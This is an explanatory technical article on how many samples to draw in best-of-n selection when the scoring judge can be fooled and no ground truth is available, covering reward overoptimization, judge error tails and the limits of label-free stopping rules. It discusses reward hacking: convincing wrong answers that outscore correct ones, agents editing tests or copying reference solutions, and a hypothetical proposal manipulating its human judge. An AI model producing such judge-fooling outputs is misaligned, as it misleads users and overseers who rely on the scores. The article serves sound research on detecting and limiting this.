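# Choosing the number of samples in best-of-n selection when the judge can be fooled and no ground truth exists

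## Best-of-n selection and the missing labels

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better answers from an AI model without retraining it. The model answers the same prompt n times, a judge scores the answers, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Engineers also call it reranking or rejection sampling. It works for anything a model can produce more than once, such as an essay, a proof, a software patch, or a robot's next movement. A larger n usually helps at first because the judge has more answers to choose from. But if the judge scores some wrong answers higher than right ones, a larger n also makes it more likely that the model produces one of those wrong answers and the judge selects it.

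### The procedure and its judges

For a single prompt, the model draws n candidate answers independently with the same settings, and they differ because sampling is random. The judge scores each candidate. The system returns the one with the highest score, called the winner here, and discards the rest. At n = 1 the judge has no influence.

Best-of-n selection doesn't change the model itself. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, it can only return outputs that the model already produces with some probability, and its chance of finding a rare one depends on how rare it is and how many samples the system draws. An answer that comes up once in a thousand tries hardly matters at n = 1, but it is more likely than not to appear among a thousand candidates.

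The judge can be a person. According to the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, OpenAI's coding tool Codex offers several solutions to one task and the user picks one. More often the judge is a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual training method. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the model learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people prefer. A score of 3.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another score.

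A general language model can also judge the candidates. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had a model check its own candidates and found that its reasoning results kept improving as they scaled this up. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) describes researchers picking the best of many attempts "without knowing the true answer ahead of time", using a majority vote, a second copy of the model, or a learned scorer. With a learned scorer and compute equivalent to 256 samples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

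Several judges can form a panel, but they have to differ. *FUSE* (2026), a method for combining automatic verifiers, proves that averaging repeated verdicts from one verifier reduces noise without changing its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones).

Finally, there are mechanical judges such as test suites and proof checkers. A proof checker comes close to ground truth, but tests are less reliable. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Monkeys* that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues, had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. In a set of competition programming problems, 35 of the 122 they could check had test suites that rejected solutions listed as correct.

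### True quality and the turning point

All these judges are meant to measure true quality, or how good an answer really is. True quality is binary for an arithmetic problem and a matter of degree for an essay. A gold label is a trusted record of an answer's true quality. A convincing error is a wrong answer that the judge scores above correct ones.

Producing a right answer and recognizing it are separate abilities, and Brown and colleagues found a large gap between them. They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from a small Llama model on the MATH benchmark. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among the candidates rose from 82.9% at n = 100 to 98.44% at n = 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of their selection methods (voting, a reward model, or both) was from 40.50% to 41.41%, so the methods often failed to select correct answers that were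 among the candidates.

That is a plateau, whereas a decline requires convincing errors. A hypothetical example shows how few are enough. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a question are plainly wrong, 39% are right and 1% are convincing errors. Suppose also that the judge always ranks convincing errors first, right answers next and plain errors last.

| n | Winner is right | Winner is a convincing error |
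| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 39% | 1% |
| 2 | 62% | 2% |
| 4 | 83% | 4% |
| 8 | 91% | 8% |
| 16 | 85% | 15% |
| 64 | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 8% | 92% |

The best choice is n = 8, the turning point, where the winner's expected true quality peaks. But the winner's average score rises all the way down the table, so someone watching only the scores would see steady progress.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this point the hacking threshold. "Reward hacking" is the common name for gains in score that come at the expense of real quality. They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, expected true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. Quality can therefore keep improving, fall from the first extra sample, rise and then fall, or dip and then recover. The next section gives the formula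 for the winner's quality that determines which of these happens.

### How the decline first became measurable

People had long noticed that optimizing hard for an imperfect measure spoils it (Goodhart's law), but measuring the effect in language models was expensive because humans had to grade huge numbers of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and used the smaller models as judges in best-of-n. Since the gold model could grade any selected answer at almost no cost, they could plot true quality (as defined in their setup) against n.

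It rose and then fell. The curve followed a simple form:

R = d(α − βd), with d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

R is the winner's gold score, measured relative to the model's average without selection. d measures how far selection moves the output from what the model normally produces, and α and β depend on the judge. R peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this form from results only up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. Judges trained on more data gave higher gold scores and a milder decline after the peak.

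In this formula, d grows slowly with n. Going from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000 only raises d from about 2.4 to 3.2. A small error in estimating the value of d at the peak therefore becomes a large error in n. If the true peak is at n = 1,000, an estimate of d that is 10% too high leads to n of roughly 3,500.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the setup with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and n up to 8,192. They found that the gain at the peak grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the judge, so extra comparisons increase it slowly. They located each peak using the gold curve, which is not available outside such an experiment. They describe the real gold reward as one "that is never observed". The HedgeTune algorithm of Khalaf and colleagues, which computes the hacking threshold,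 also needs true scores as input.

Gao and colleagues also note that their method doesn't account for human labellers sometimes choosing answers that only appear to be what they wanted, because its gold model is right by definition. A later section covers experts who are themselves fooled.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, looked for this decline in public collections of answers with known correctness and found it rarely, and only in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers per math problem, none of four reward models produced a clear decline when given both the question and the answer. When the researchers hid the question from one of them, its peak moved from n = 64 to n = 4. However, the public collections held only 32 answers per prompt, and Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers used to estimate it.

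*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) offers narrower reassurance. An automated check of 2,300 passing attempts by AI agents flagged only 17 as reward hacking, with no growth between n = 4 and n = 8. The check looked for cheating, such as edits to the tests or copying from the reference solution, so it would not have flagged an incorrect program that passed weak tests without cheating. These results are a good reason not to assume that every judge fails at small n, but they don't show at what n a given judge does fail.

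### What "no ground truth" can mean

In the hardest situation, nobody will ever have trusted labels, as with strategic advice whose consequences no one can trace or a long argument that no available person can check. The only evidence is the judge's scores and, if there are several judges, their disagreements. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, offer a stopping rule for this case. They fit two bell curves to the scores, treat the higher one as the correct answers and the lower one as the incorrect ones, and calculate when further sampling is likely to do harm. FUSE combines a panel of verifiers without any labelled data. Methods like these replace labels with an assumption that nobody can test in this situation. Convincing errors score high by definition, so the stopping rule may well count them among the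 correct answers.

When experts can establish the truth, it is possible to measure the judge's errors, even if each verdict takes hours or a lot of money. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) measures a verifier's errors in a small pilot, then uses the results to decide how far to rely on it and how much to sample. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts re-checked answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. The share of wrong answers rose with the number of attempts the model had needed before one passed, and language models doing the same re-check underestimated the problem.

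The number of expert labels needed to find the scorer's errors depends heavily on which answers the experts see. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) analyzes a simple model in which bad outputs that the scorer overrates have a small total probability ε. The scorer looks well calibrated on ordinary samples because these outputs rarely appear. Finding them by labelling ordinary samples takes on the order of 1/ε times as many labels as a well-aimed search. If ε is one in a thousand, a label budget that is ample for such a search is far too small for labelling ordinary samples.

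In the remaining case, labels arrive after deployment, such as when a patch breaks something or a forecast comes due. A team can then lower n or withhold doubtful answers if too many winners turn out wrong, though the early mistakes will already have reached people. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies systems that may reply "I don't know" and that learn from partial feedback when to do so, with the aim of limiting the share of errors among the answers they do give. Partial feedback makes it harder to choose n in best-of-n, because the team sees only how the winner turned out. A team that always runs n = 64 learns little about how n = 8 would have performed unless it sometimes sends out the n = 8 choice instead.

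### A better average and a correct winner

The turning point concerns whether a larger n helps on average, over many draws and usually over many prompts. It doesn't establish whether a particular answer is correct, because a good average can hide bad cases.

Choosing n by average performance can hide tasks on which a larger n does harm, as Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*. Their robot controller proposes n short movements, and a physics simulator with deliberately built-in errors picks one. Across 60 task settings, raising n from 1 to 75 increased the average rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%. But on one task, handing over a soda, completion fell from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75. On another, placing a banana, the share of runs that broke a safety rule rose from 40% at n = 5 to 80% at n = 50. Each of these single-task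 figures rests on ten runs, and the researchers picked the tasks because they showed the effect, so the sizes of these changes are rough.

Language models show a similar spread. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) examined best-of-64 on 500 math problems and found that the chance that the selected answer was correct varied by problem. Selection often beat a single sample but still failed to return the right answer reliably.

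The winner's score does not establish that it is correct, either. If all candidates are equally good, the winner is the one whose score has the largest upward error, and *Decision System Engineering* (2026) shows that the expected overestimate grows with n. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) adds that a larger pool cannot improve accuracy at a fixed score, so a winner that scores 0.85 among a hundred candidates deserves no more trust than a lone answer that scores 0.85, and possibly less. Accuracy at a given score also depends on the difficulty of the question. Among answers that one verifier scored between 0.8 and 0.9, 98.3% were right on the easiest questions and 75.6% on the hardest. Asking a language-model judge how sure it is helps only somewhat. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a test on 490 pairs of answers. Where the judge gave the first answer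 an average 69% chance of being better, that answer was better 46% of the time.

So a team may choose a sensible n and still need to check the winning sample separately before acting on it. Choosing n comes first, and the problem is to set it near the turning point using only the judge's scores and perhaps a few expert verdicts.

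## How a larger n comes to select convincing errors

The judge affects best-of-n only by ranking the candidates, so doubling every score or adding 10 to each leaves the winner unchanged. It is therefore easier to describe an answer by its quantile u, the share of the model's possible answers to the prompt that score below it. The response curve Q(u) gives the average true quality of the answers at each quantile, and this curve is enough to determine the winner's expected quality at every n.

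### The winner's expected quality

Leaving ties aside, a randomly drawn candidate is equally likely to land at any quantile between 0 and 1. The winner is the candidate with the largest u. It lies below a given level u only if all n candidates do, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the winner's quantile is the derivative of that, n·uⁿ⁻¹, and weighting Q by this density gives the winner's expected true quality:

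V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

At n = 1 the density is flat, and V(1) is the model's average. As n grows, the weight moves to the top of the ranking. The winner comes from the top 1% of answers 47% of the time at n = 64 and 92% of the time at n = 256. Most published measures of reward models average over the whole range of answers, as Gui and colleagues point out, so a fault confined to the top 1% hardly affects those measures.

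Here is an example that the formula solves exactly. Of a model's answers to some question, 30% are correct, 69.5% are plainly wrong, and 0.5% are convincing errors. As in the earlier example, the judge puts convincing errors first, correct answers next and plain errors last. Q(u) is then 0 up to u = 0.695, 1 from there to u = 0.995, and 0 again at the top. The integral comes to

V(n) = 0.995ⁿ − 0.695ⁿ

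The same result follows from counting. The first term is the probability that none of the n candidates is a convincing error. The second removes the cases in which all n are plainly wrong.

| n | Winner is correct | Winner is a convincing error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 75% | 2% |
| 8 | 91% | 4% |
| 12 | 93% | 6% |
| 16 | 92% | 8% |
| 64 | 73% | 27% |
| 256 | 28% | 72% |

This judge is excellent by the usual standard. Given one correct and one wrong answer, it prefers the correct one 99.3% of the time, because 70% of all samples are wrong but only 0.5% of all samples are wrong answers that outrank correct ones. Yet at n = 256 the system is correct slightly less often than if it simply returned its first answer.

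Yano and colleagues show that going from one candidate to two helps exactly when the judge ranks more than half of correct–wrong pairs correctly. In the example, this step raises accuracy from 30% to 51%. For large n, accuracy depends on whether correct or wrong answers dominate the very highest scores, and a judge can rank pairs very well but still give those scores mostly to wrong answers.

### What one more sample adds

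Suppose the system already has n candidates and draws another. Nothing changes unless the newcomer outscores the current leader. If it does, expected quality changes by the difference between Q at the newcomer's quantile and Q at the leader's, which is the sum of all the rises and falls of Q between the two. A particular level u lies between them when the first n candidates are all below u (probability uⁿ) and the newcomer is above it (probability 1 − u). Adding up over all levels gives

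V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

where dQ(u) is the change in Q at u, positive where better scores mean better answers and negative where they mean worse ones.

The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1), or roughly 1 − 1/n. It shrinks away from that point because the best of the first n answers almost certainly exceeds a much lower score already, and the extra answer is unlikely to reach a much higher one. The gain from an extra sample therefore depends mostly on whether quality rises or falls with score around the top 1/n of answers. This is around the 91st percentile at n = 10 and the 99.6th at n = 250.

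In the example, Q changes at only two places. It jumps up by 1 at u = 0.695 and down by 1 at u = 0.995, so the gain is

0.305 × 0.695ⁿ − 0.005 × 0.995ⁿ

The first term is the chance that the new sample replaces a plain error with something better. It shrinks quickly, because after a dozen samples the leading answer is seldom a plain error. The second term, which includes the chance that a convincing error replaces a correct answer, barely shrinks. The twelfth sample adds 0.08 percentage points of accuracy and the thirteenth subtracts about the same amount, so accuracy peaks at n = 12.

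If convincing errors are ten times rarer, at 0.05% of answers, and plain errors make up the difference, accuracy peaks at n = 18 instead of n = 12. Peak accuracy rises to 99%, and accuracy at n = 256 is still 88%. In this example, the best n depends rather weakly on how common convincing errors are, but the accuracy lost by choosing a far larger n depends on it strongly.

Rare errors at the top are also hard to notice at small n. Gui and colleagues prove that if two judges have the same response curve except in the top fraction δ of answers, their results at a given n differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, or roughly nδ when nδ is small, with quality measured from 0 to 1. For the 0.5% of convincing errors, the difference at n = 8 is at most about 4 percentage points. A trial at n = 8 could therefore look almost the same for this judge and for one that makes no such errors, so extrapolating a rising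 curve is unsafe. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives a related bound on how far best-of-n can fall short. One term covers answers on which the judge and the truth disagree, which best-of-n becomes more likely to select as n grows. This bound limits the possible damage, whereas the formula for one more sample gives the exact n at which the damage begins, if Q is known.

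### One peak or several

A natural way to choose n is to increase it until true quality first falls. This rule requires labels and assumes that the first fall starts a permanent decline.

The theorem of Khalaf and colleagues, by which expected quality turns at most once as n grows, seems to go most of the way towards justifying it. The theorem requires true quality to be bounded and puts no condition on the shape of Q. Stated that broadly, it is false. Suppose the correct answers occupy the quantiles from 0.5 to 0.9 and also the top 0.1%, and everything else is wrong. Then

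V(n) = 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ

Accuracy rises from 40% at n = 1 to 61% at n = 3, drops to 5% around n = 45, then climbs to 63% by n = 1,000 and continues toward 100%, so it changes direction twice. The proof fails in its last step, which applies a theorem about counting sign changes to a function that changes with n, although the theorem covers only fixed functions. This matters in practice because HedgeTune, the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues built on this result, searches for the point where the slope of V is zero, and on a curve like this one it could select the minimum.

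Gui and colleagues prove the weaker statement that V has at most as many turns as Q, so best-of-n can smooth out a turn in the response curve but can't create one. If Q never falls, neither does V. If Q rises to a single peak and then declines, V has at most one peak.

Suppose Q has a single peak, rising up to some quantile u* and falling beyond it. Levels below u* then contribute positively to the gain from one more sample, and levels above it contribute negatively. Raising n by one multiplies the contribution of each level u by u, so the positive contributions, which come from smaller values of u, all shrink by a larger factor than the negative ones. Once the negative contributions outweigh the positive ones, they do so for every larger n.

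The "stop at the first fall" rule requires true quality, Q, to rise with the judge's score up to one point and never rise again after it. If Q falls first and rises later, the rule stops at n = 1 and misses the later rise. If Q has several peaks, the rule stops at the first peak of V, which may be far from the highest.

Gui and colleagues note that averaging over prompts can break the condition even when every prompt meets it. The two-turn curve above illustrates this. Suppose the prompts fall into two equal groups. In the first group, the correct answers sit between the 50th and 90th percentiles, so V peaks at n = 3 and then falls toward zero. In the second, the model is right only once in a thousand attempts, but the judge always ranks the correct answer first, so V keeps rising. The average over both groups is exactly half the two-turn curve. Someone following the average would stop at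 n = 3, which suits the first group but is far too few for the second. Plotting a separate curve for each group would show this.

### How the judge's errors are distributed

Whether Q bends down at the top depends on which answers reach extreme scores. When answers are simply right or wrong, Bayes' rule gives

odds that an answer with score s is correct = overall odds × p₁(s)/p₀(s)

Here p₁ and p₀ are the densities of the score s among correct and wrong answers. When n is large, the outcome depends on how the ratio p₁/p₀ behaves as s rises. If the ratio grows without limit, the winner is almost certainly correct. If it tends to 1, the winner is no more likely to be correct than a random candidate. If it tends to 0, the winner is almost certainly wrong.

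The standard model of the ratio treats the score as true quality plus a random error independent of quality. A very high score can then come from a very good answer or from a large error in the answer's favor. The better the answer, the smaller the error needed to produce that score. The ratio therefore depends on how much more likely a slightly smaller error is than a slightly larger one, far out in the tail of the error distribution.

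With Gaussian error, the bell curve drops ever more steeply, so at extreme scores the smaller error is overwhelmingly more likely. As n grows, the winner's quality therefore approaches the best the model can produce. Gui and colleagues prove that V never falls as n increases, for Gaussian error and for every other error distribution whose density has a concave logarithm. But quality improves slowly. When it is a matter of degree, squaring n removes only about 29% of the remaining shortfall once n is large.

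If the judge's error follows a Laplace distribution, its tails drop by the same factor for each additional unit, however far out. An extreme score therefore improves the odds that an answer is correct by only a fixed factor. Say 30% of answers are correct, correct answers have quality 1 and wrong ones 0, and the Laplace error has a scale of 0.5. An extreme score then multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, so accuracy levels off at 76%. Extra samples beyond that point neither raise nor lower accuracy.

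The tails of heavy-tailed distributions, such as the Pareto or the log-normal, fall so slowly that an error of 101 is almost as likely as an error of 100. An extreme score therefore carries almost no information about quality, and V returns to the model's average as n grows. If selection helps at any n, there must be a best n, and it can be small. Gui and colleagues computed the peak exactly for a model that is right half the time, using Student's t distribution, a bell curve whose tails get heavier as its parameter ν falls. The peak was at n = 5 for ν = 1, n = 11 for ν = 3, and between n = 22 and n = 24 for ν = 5. Tripling the size of the errors hardly moved these peaks.

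Simulations up to n = 512 tested six levels of correlation between score and true quality. With Gaussian or Laplace error, there was no statistically supported decline in the true quality of the selected sample as n grew. With Student's t error, there was one at every level of correlation when the degrees of freedom, ν, were 6 or less. A more accurate judge made the decline smaller and made it start at a larger n. At ν = 2.5, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the fall after it from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality. At ν = 30, quality was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

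In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had already proved a version of this contrast between light and heavy tails for quality that has no upper limit. They considered answers whose scores exceed a threshold, and asked what happens to their average quality as the threshold rises. If the error has heavy tails, and much heavier ones than quality itself, average quality returns to the overall average. If the error's tails are lighter than exponential, average quality grows without limit. They also examined two real reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B, gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests light-tailed error. But Gui and colleagues prove that even a small admixture of heavy-tailed error eventually brings quality back to the average, and a sample of 16,000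 could easily miss it.

A more serious problem is the assumption that error is independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge real reward models probably violate. With independent error, the worst long-run outcome is the plain average. In the running example, accuracy instead falls to zero, well below the 30% average, because the judge makes its large errors only on wrong answers. A reader makes a similar objection in the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post that led to the paper by Kwa and colleagues. The reader argues that if a research proposal contains very clever manipulation of its human judge, the resulting error won't behave like independent noise.

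Even Gaussian error can ruin selection once its size depends on quality. Suppose the scores of correct answers have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and those of wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. This judge ranks 91% of correct–wrong pairs correctly. But a score of 10 is 7 standard deviations above the mean for a correct answer and only 5 for a wrong one, and the ratio of densities favours the wrong answer by about 80,000 to 1. Yano and colleagues show that whenever correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the wider spread, accuracy first rises with n and finally goes to zero. They give a rough value for the n at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one:

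n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

In this example, n* is e^4.5, or about 90. This is only a rough estimate of where the peak falls, and it is very sensitive to its inputs. If the standard deviations differed by 0.8 instead of 1, n* would be about 1,100.

Gui and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations in which the judge's error was largest on the worst answers. Quality declined in four of six settings, including one with a ranking accuracy of 82.8%. In the most severe setting, quality peaked at n = 4 and was below that of a random candidate by n = 512. When they made the error largest on the best answers, quality was still rising at n = 512 in all six settings.

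Selection can also stall when the judge's errors are no larger on bad answers than on good ones. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* describes a case where true quality follows a standard normal distribution. If the judge's error has a standard deviation of 2 on every answer, selecting for high scores improves quality without limit. But if the judge becomes perfect on answers more than one standard deviation from the average in either direction, and its error on the mediocre ones stays the same, quality at extreme scores levels off at one standard deviation above the average, the upper edge of the mediocre range. (The commenter expected it to return to the average.) The judge now scores outstanding answers accurately but still occasionally overrates a mediocre one by a large amount, so mediocre answers come to dominate the highest scores. Improving a judge only on very good and very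 bad answers can therefore make large-n selection worse.

### Judges that only accept or reject

A test suite that passes or fails each program doesn't rank the programs that pass. Let s be the probability that a judge of this kind accepts a candidate, and a the probability that a candidate is correct and the judge accepts it. If the system picks at random among the accepted candidates and returns nothing when there are none, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* derives the probability of returning a correct answer as

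(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The first factor, a/s, is the judge's precision, meaning the share of accepted answers that are correct. It does not depend on n. The second factor is the chance that the judge accepts at least one of the n candidates. On a single task, the chance of success therefore rises with n and levels off at a/s.

In the running example, suppose the judge accepts the correct answers and the convincing errors and rejects the plain errors, so that a = 0.30 and s = 0.305. Success reaches 97% at n = 12 and 98% at n = 64, and stays at 98% for larger n. The same answers fool the judge as before, but because it doesn't rank the answers it accepts, convincing errors win only in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, about one time in sixty. The response curve Q is flat across the accepted group, so there is no downturn for a larger n to reach.

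Picking the highest-scoring sample can be more accurate than choosing at random. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes that this replaces the judge's average precision with its precision at its highest scores, which may be higher or lower. A team whose judge is most reliable when it gives its highest scores would lose accuracy by choosing at random.

Some systems return a random candidate when the judge rejects them all. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the formula for this case, which is the one above plus (1 − s)ⁿ times the share of correct answers among the rejected ones. Accuracy still levels off at a/s, and it falls with n only if the judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, find a similar plateau in a more general setting. Its height depends on how much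 more often the verifier accepts correct answers than wrong ones.

Success can level off much more slowly over a mixture of tasks, because some tasks have almost no wrong answers that pass, and success on those can keep growing long after the others have reached their ceilings. But on a task the model cannot solve, a larger n only makes it more likely that some wrong answer passes, which matters whenever a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

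### The same answers, judged without the question

Gui and colleagues ran the clearest test on real answers of how the judge alone can move the peak. When they hid the question from a reward model, its peak moved from n = 64 to n = 4. The answers came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model working on the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. The reward models scored the same answers several times, and the researchers changed only the models' input, so any difference in V(n) had to come from a difference in Q.

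The reward model whose peak moved was Tulu-3 8B. Checking every n, rather than a selection, puts the two peaks at 68 and 3. A judge that lacks knowledge of the question seems to be quickly fooled by answers that merely look good.

Two controls complicate that reading. The answer-only test changed the format as well as removing the question. The researchers submitted the answer as a user's message, whereas the model normally receives a question from the user followed by an answer from the assistant. The first control kept the usual format and replaced the question with "[Question omitted]". The second paired each answer with a question from a different problem.

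| What Tulu-3 8B saw | Ranking accuracy | Accuracy of the top 1% of answers, relative to average | Peak n | Fall from peak to n = 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points, not significant |
| Answer only | 58.1% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points |
| "[Question omitted]" and answer | 69.8% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points, not significant |
| Wrong question and answer | 61.3% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 points, not significant |

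With the question masked and the format intact, the judge did nearly as well as with the full question. The collapse at n = 4 therefore cannot be due to the missing question alone, and the unusual format probably played a large part. The peak at n = 64 is also uncertain, because the fall after it is too small to distinguish from chance. A second reward model, Skywork's 4-billion-parameter model, showed no decline when given only the answer or when the question was masked. With the wrong question, its accuracy peaked at n = 8 and then fell by 2.3 points, also not a significant decline. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, removing the question produced no significant decline for any of the four reward models tested.

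Whatever its cause, the answer-only case behaves as the formulas predict. A peak at n = 3 suggests that Q starts to fall near the 75th percentile, so the judge's ranking was already failing well below its highest scores. Answers in the top 1% were indeed worse than average. They tended to be shorter than the rest, with fewer equations, and they less often put the final result in a box. The grading program read results only from those boxes, so some of the winners it marked wrong may have reached the right result without boxing it. Part of the 6-point fall could then be due to the judge not penalizing unboxed results.

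## What the judge's own scores can and cannot show

A team without labels can use the judge's scores to see how fast the winning score climbs as n grows, how widely the candidates' scores spread, and whether several candidates tie at the top, in which case more samples mostly add more ties. But the scores alone can't show where the turning point is, because it depends on the response curve Q, the average true quality at each rank, and the scores determine only which answer holds which rank.

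### One set of scores, many turning points

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that collecting more scores cannot fill this gap. For a fixed prompt, they write the score that judge j gives to answer a as

r_j(a) = q(a) + b_j + e_j(a)

Here q(a) is the answer's true quality, b_j is the judge's general leniency or harshness on this prompt, and e_j(a) is the rest of its error, which varies from answer to answer and averages zero over the model's answers. Now take any function h(a) that also averages zero, and use it to define a new true quality and new errors:

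q′(a) = q(a) + h(a)  and  e′_j(a) = e_j(a) − h(a)

When these are added up, h cancels and every score is the same as before. For example, an answer that scores 0.9 may be a 0.9 answer that the judge rated accurately, or a 0.2 answer that it overrated by 0.7. We cannot tell which from this score or any other score the judge could give.

This freedom can put the turning point almost anywhere. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are correct and that the judge gives no two answers the same score. If the correct answers are the top 30%, accuracy is 1 − 0.7ⁿ and never falls. If the top 0.5% are convincing errors and the correct answers fill the next 30%, accuracy peaks at n = 12, as in the earlier example. The first case becomes the second when h is −1 for the top 0.5%, +1 for the answers between the 69.5th and 70th percentiles, and 0 everywhere else. The table shows the same change with slices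 of other sizes, and the judge's scores are identical in every row.

| Convincing errors, as a share of all answers | Best n | Accuracy at the best n | Accuracy at n = 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No limit | Approaches 100% | 100% |
| 0.05% | 18 | 99% | 88% |
| 0.5% | 12 | 93% | 28% |
| 5% | 6 | 66% | 0% |

Overall accuracy is also 30% in every row, so a team that knew this figure still couldn't tell which row described its case. A separate cluster of very high scores wouldn't help either, since it could consist of the model's best answers or its most convincing errors.

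Adding judges doesn't change the argument, because the same h can be subtracted from every judge's error. The differences between the judges' scores stay the same, and so does any measure of disagreement computed from them. If h(a) is the judges' average error on answer a, the panel's average score is exactly right under the new definitions, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Even a terrible panel's scores are therefore consistent with a panel whose average ranks every answer perfectly. Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting an error common to all the judges requires either an outside measure of quality or an extra assumption about how the errors behave.

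Yano and colleagues make an assumption of this kind when they fit two bell curves to the scores. Gui and colleagues suggest looking at how quickly the scores of incorrect answers thin out at the top, to see whether the judge's errors have heavy tails. That works only if someone already knows which answers are incorrect. The spread of all the top scores can be measured without labels, but it predicted harm poorly in their data.

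Assuming a limit on the size of the panel's errors bounds the loss in quality but doesn't show where quality starts to fall. Afrin and Shihab show that if the panel's average error has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance v, the winner's true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most 2√(2v log n) on average. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, with v = 0.01, this bound is 0.47 at n = 16 and 0.67 at n = 256. It rises with every extra sample, whether or not quality is falling. The value of v also has to come from a source other than the scores, because the same scores give a different v under a different h.

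### Defects too rare to show up

With gold labels, a team would know the quality of the answers it has already drawn, but not of higher-scoring answers it has yet to draw.

The earlier bound from Gui and colleagues limits how much a defect in the top fraction δ of answers can change the winner's expected quality. The limit is the range of quality times 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is the chance that at least one of n candidates falls in that fraction. A defect that spans the full range of quality reaches this limit, so the bound cannot be improved. For a defect in the top thousandth of answers, with quality between 0 and 1, the change is at most 0.01 at n = 10, 0.10 at n = 100 and 0.63 at n = 1,000. The defect therefore has little effect on expected quality when n is well below 1/δ, but can change it by most of the possible range once n reaches 1/δ.

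The same formula shows that errors too rare to detect in a successful trial can dominate at larger n. Suppose a team has perfect labels for 256 answers to each prompt and finds that accuracy rises all the way to n = 256. The 1 in 25,000 answers that the judge scores highest could still all be wrong, because they would lower accuracy by only about one percentage point at n = 256 and by less at smaller n. At n = 100,000, the judge would select one of these wrong answers 98% of the time.

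Gui and colleagues prove more generally that, for any pool size and any margin of measurement error, some response curve matches the observed results within that margin but loses the whole benefit of selection at some larger n. If occasional gross scoring errors cause this loss, halving their frequency doubles the range of n over which they stay hidden.

Adding prompts doesn't show how best-of-n performs when n exceeds the number of answers sampled per prompt. Five hundred prompts with 256 answers each give 128,000 answers, enough for a precise average at n = 256, but they don't measure the performance of best-of-1,000.

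### Reading risk from the shape of the scores

In place of labels, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, rely on the assumption that the shape of the top scores shows when the judge is risky to trust. Their method doesn't choose n. It takes n as given and decides, separately for each prompt, how strongly to favour the highest scores:

1. Draw n answers, score them, and divide by the highest possible score, so that every score r lies between 0 and 1.
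2. Take the top K scores, with K about √n, and compute κ, the average of log[(1 − r₍K+1₎)/(1 − r)] over them. Here r₍K+1₎ is the next score down. This is the Hill estimator, a standard statistic for the extreme end of a distribution.
3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is normally the median κ over many prompts.
4. Give each answer the weight [1 + (α − 1)r/λ]^(1/(α − 1)), where λ is a fixed setting, and draw the output at random in proportion to the weights.

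When α is near 1, the weights grow exponentially with the score, and with a small λ the rule behaves much like ordinary best-of-n. When α is near 2, the weights grow roughly linearly, so the top-scoring sample has only a modest advantage.

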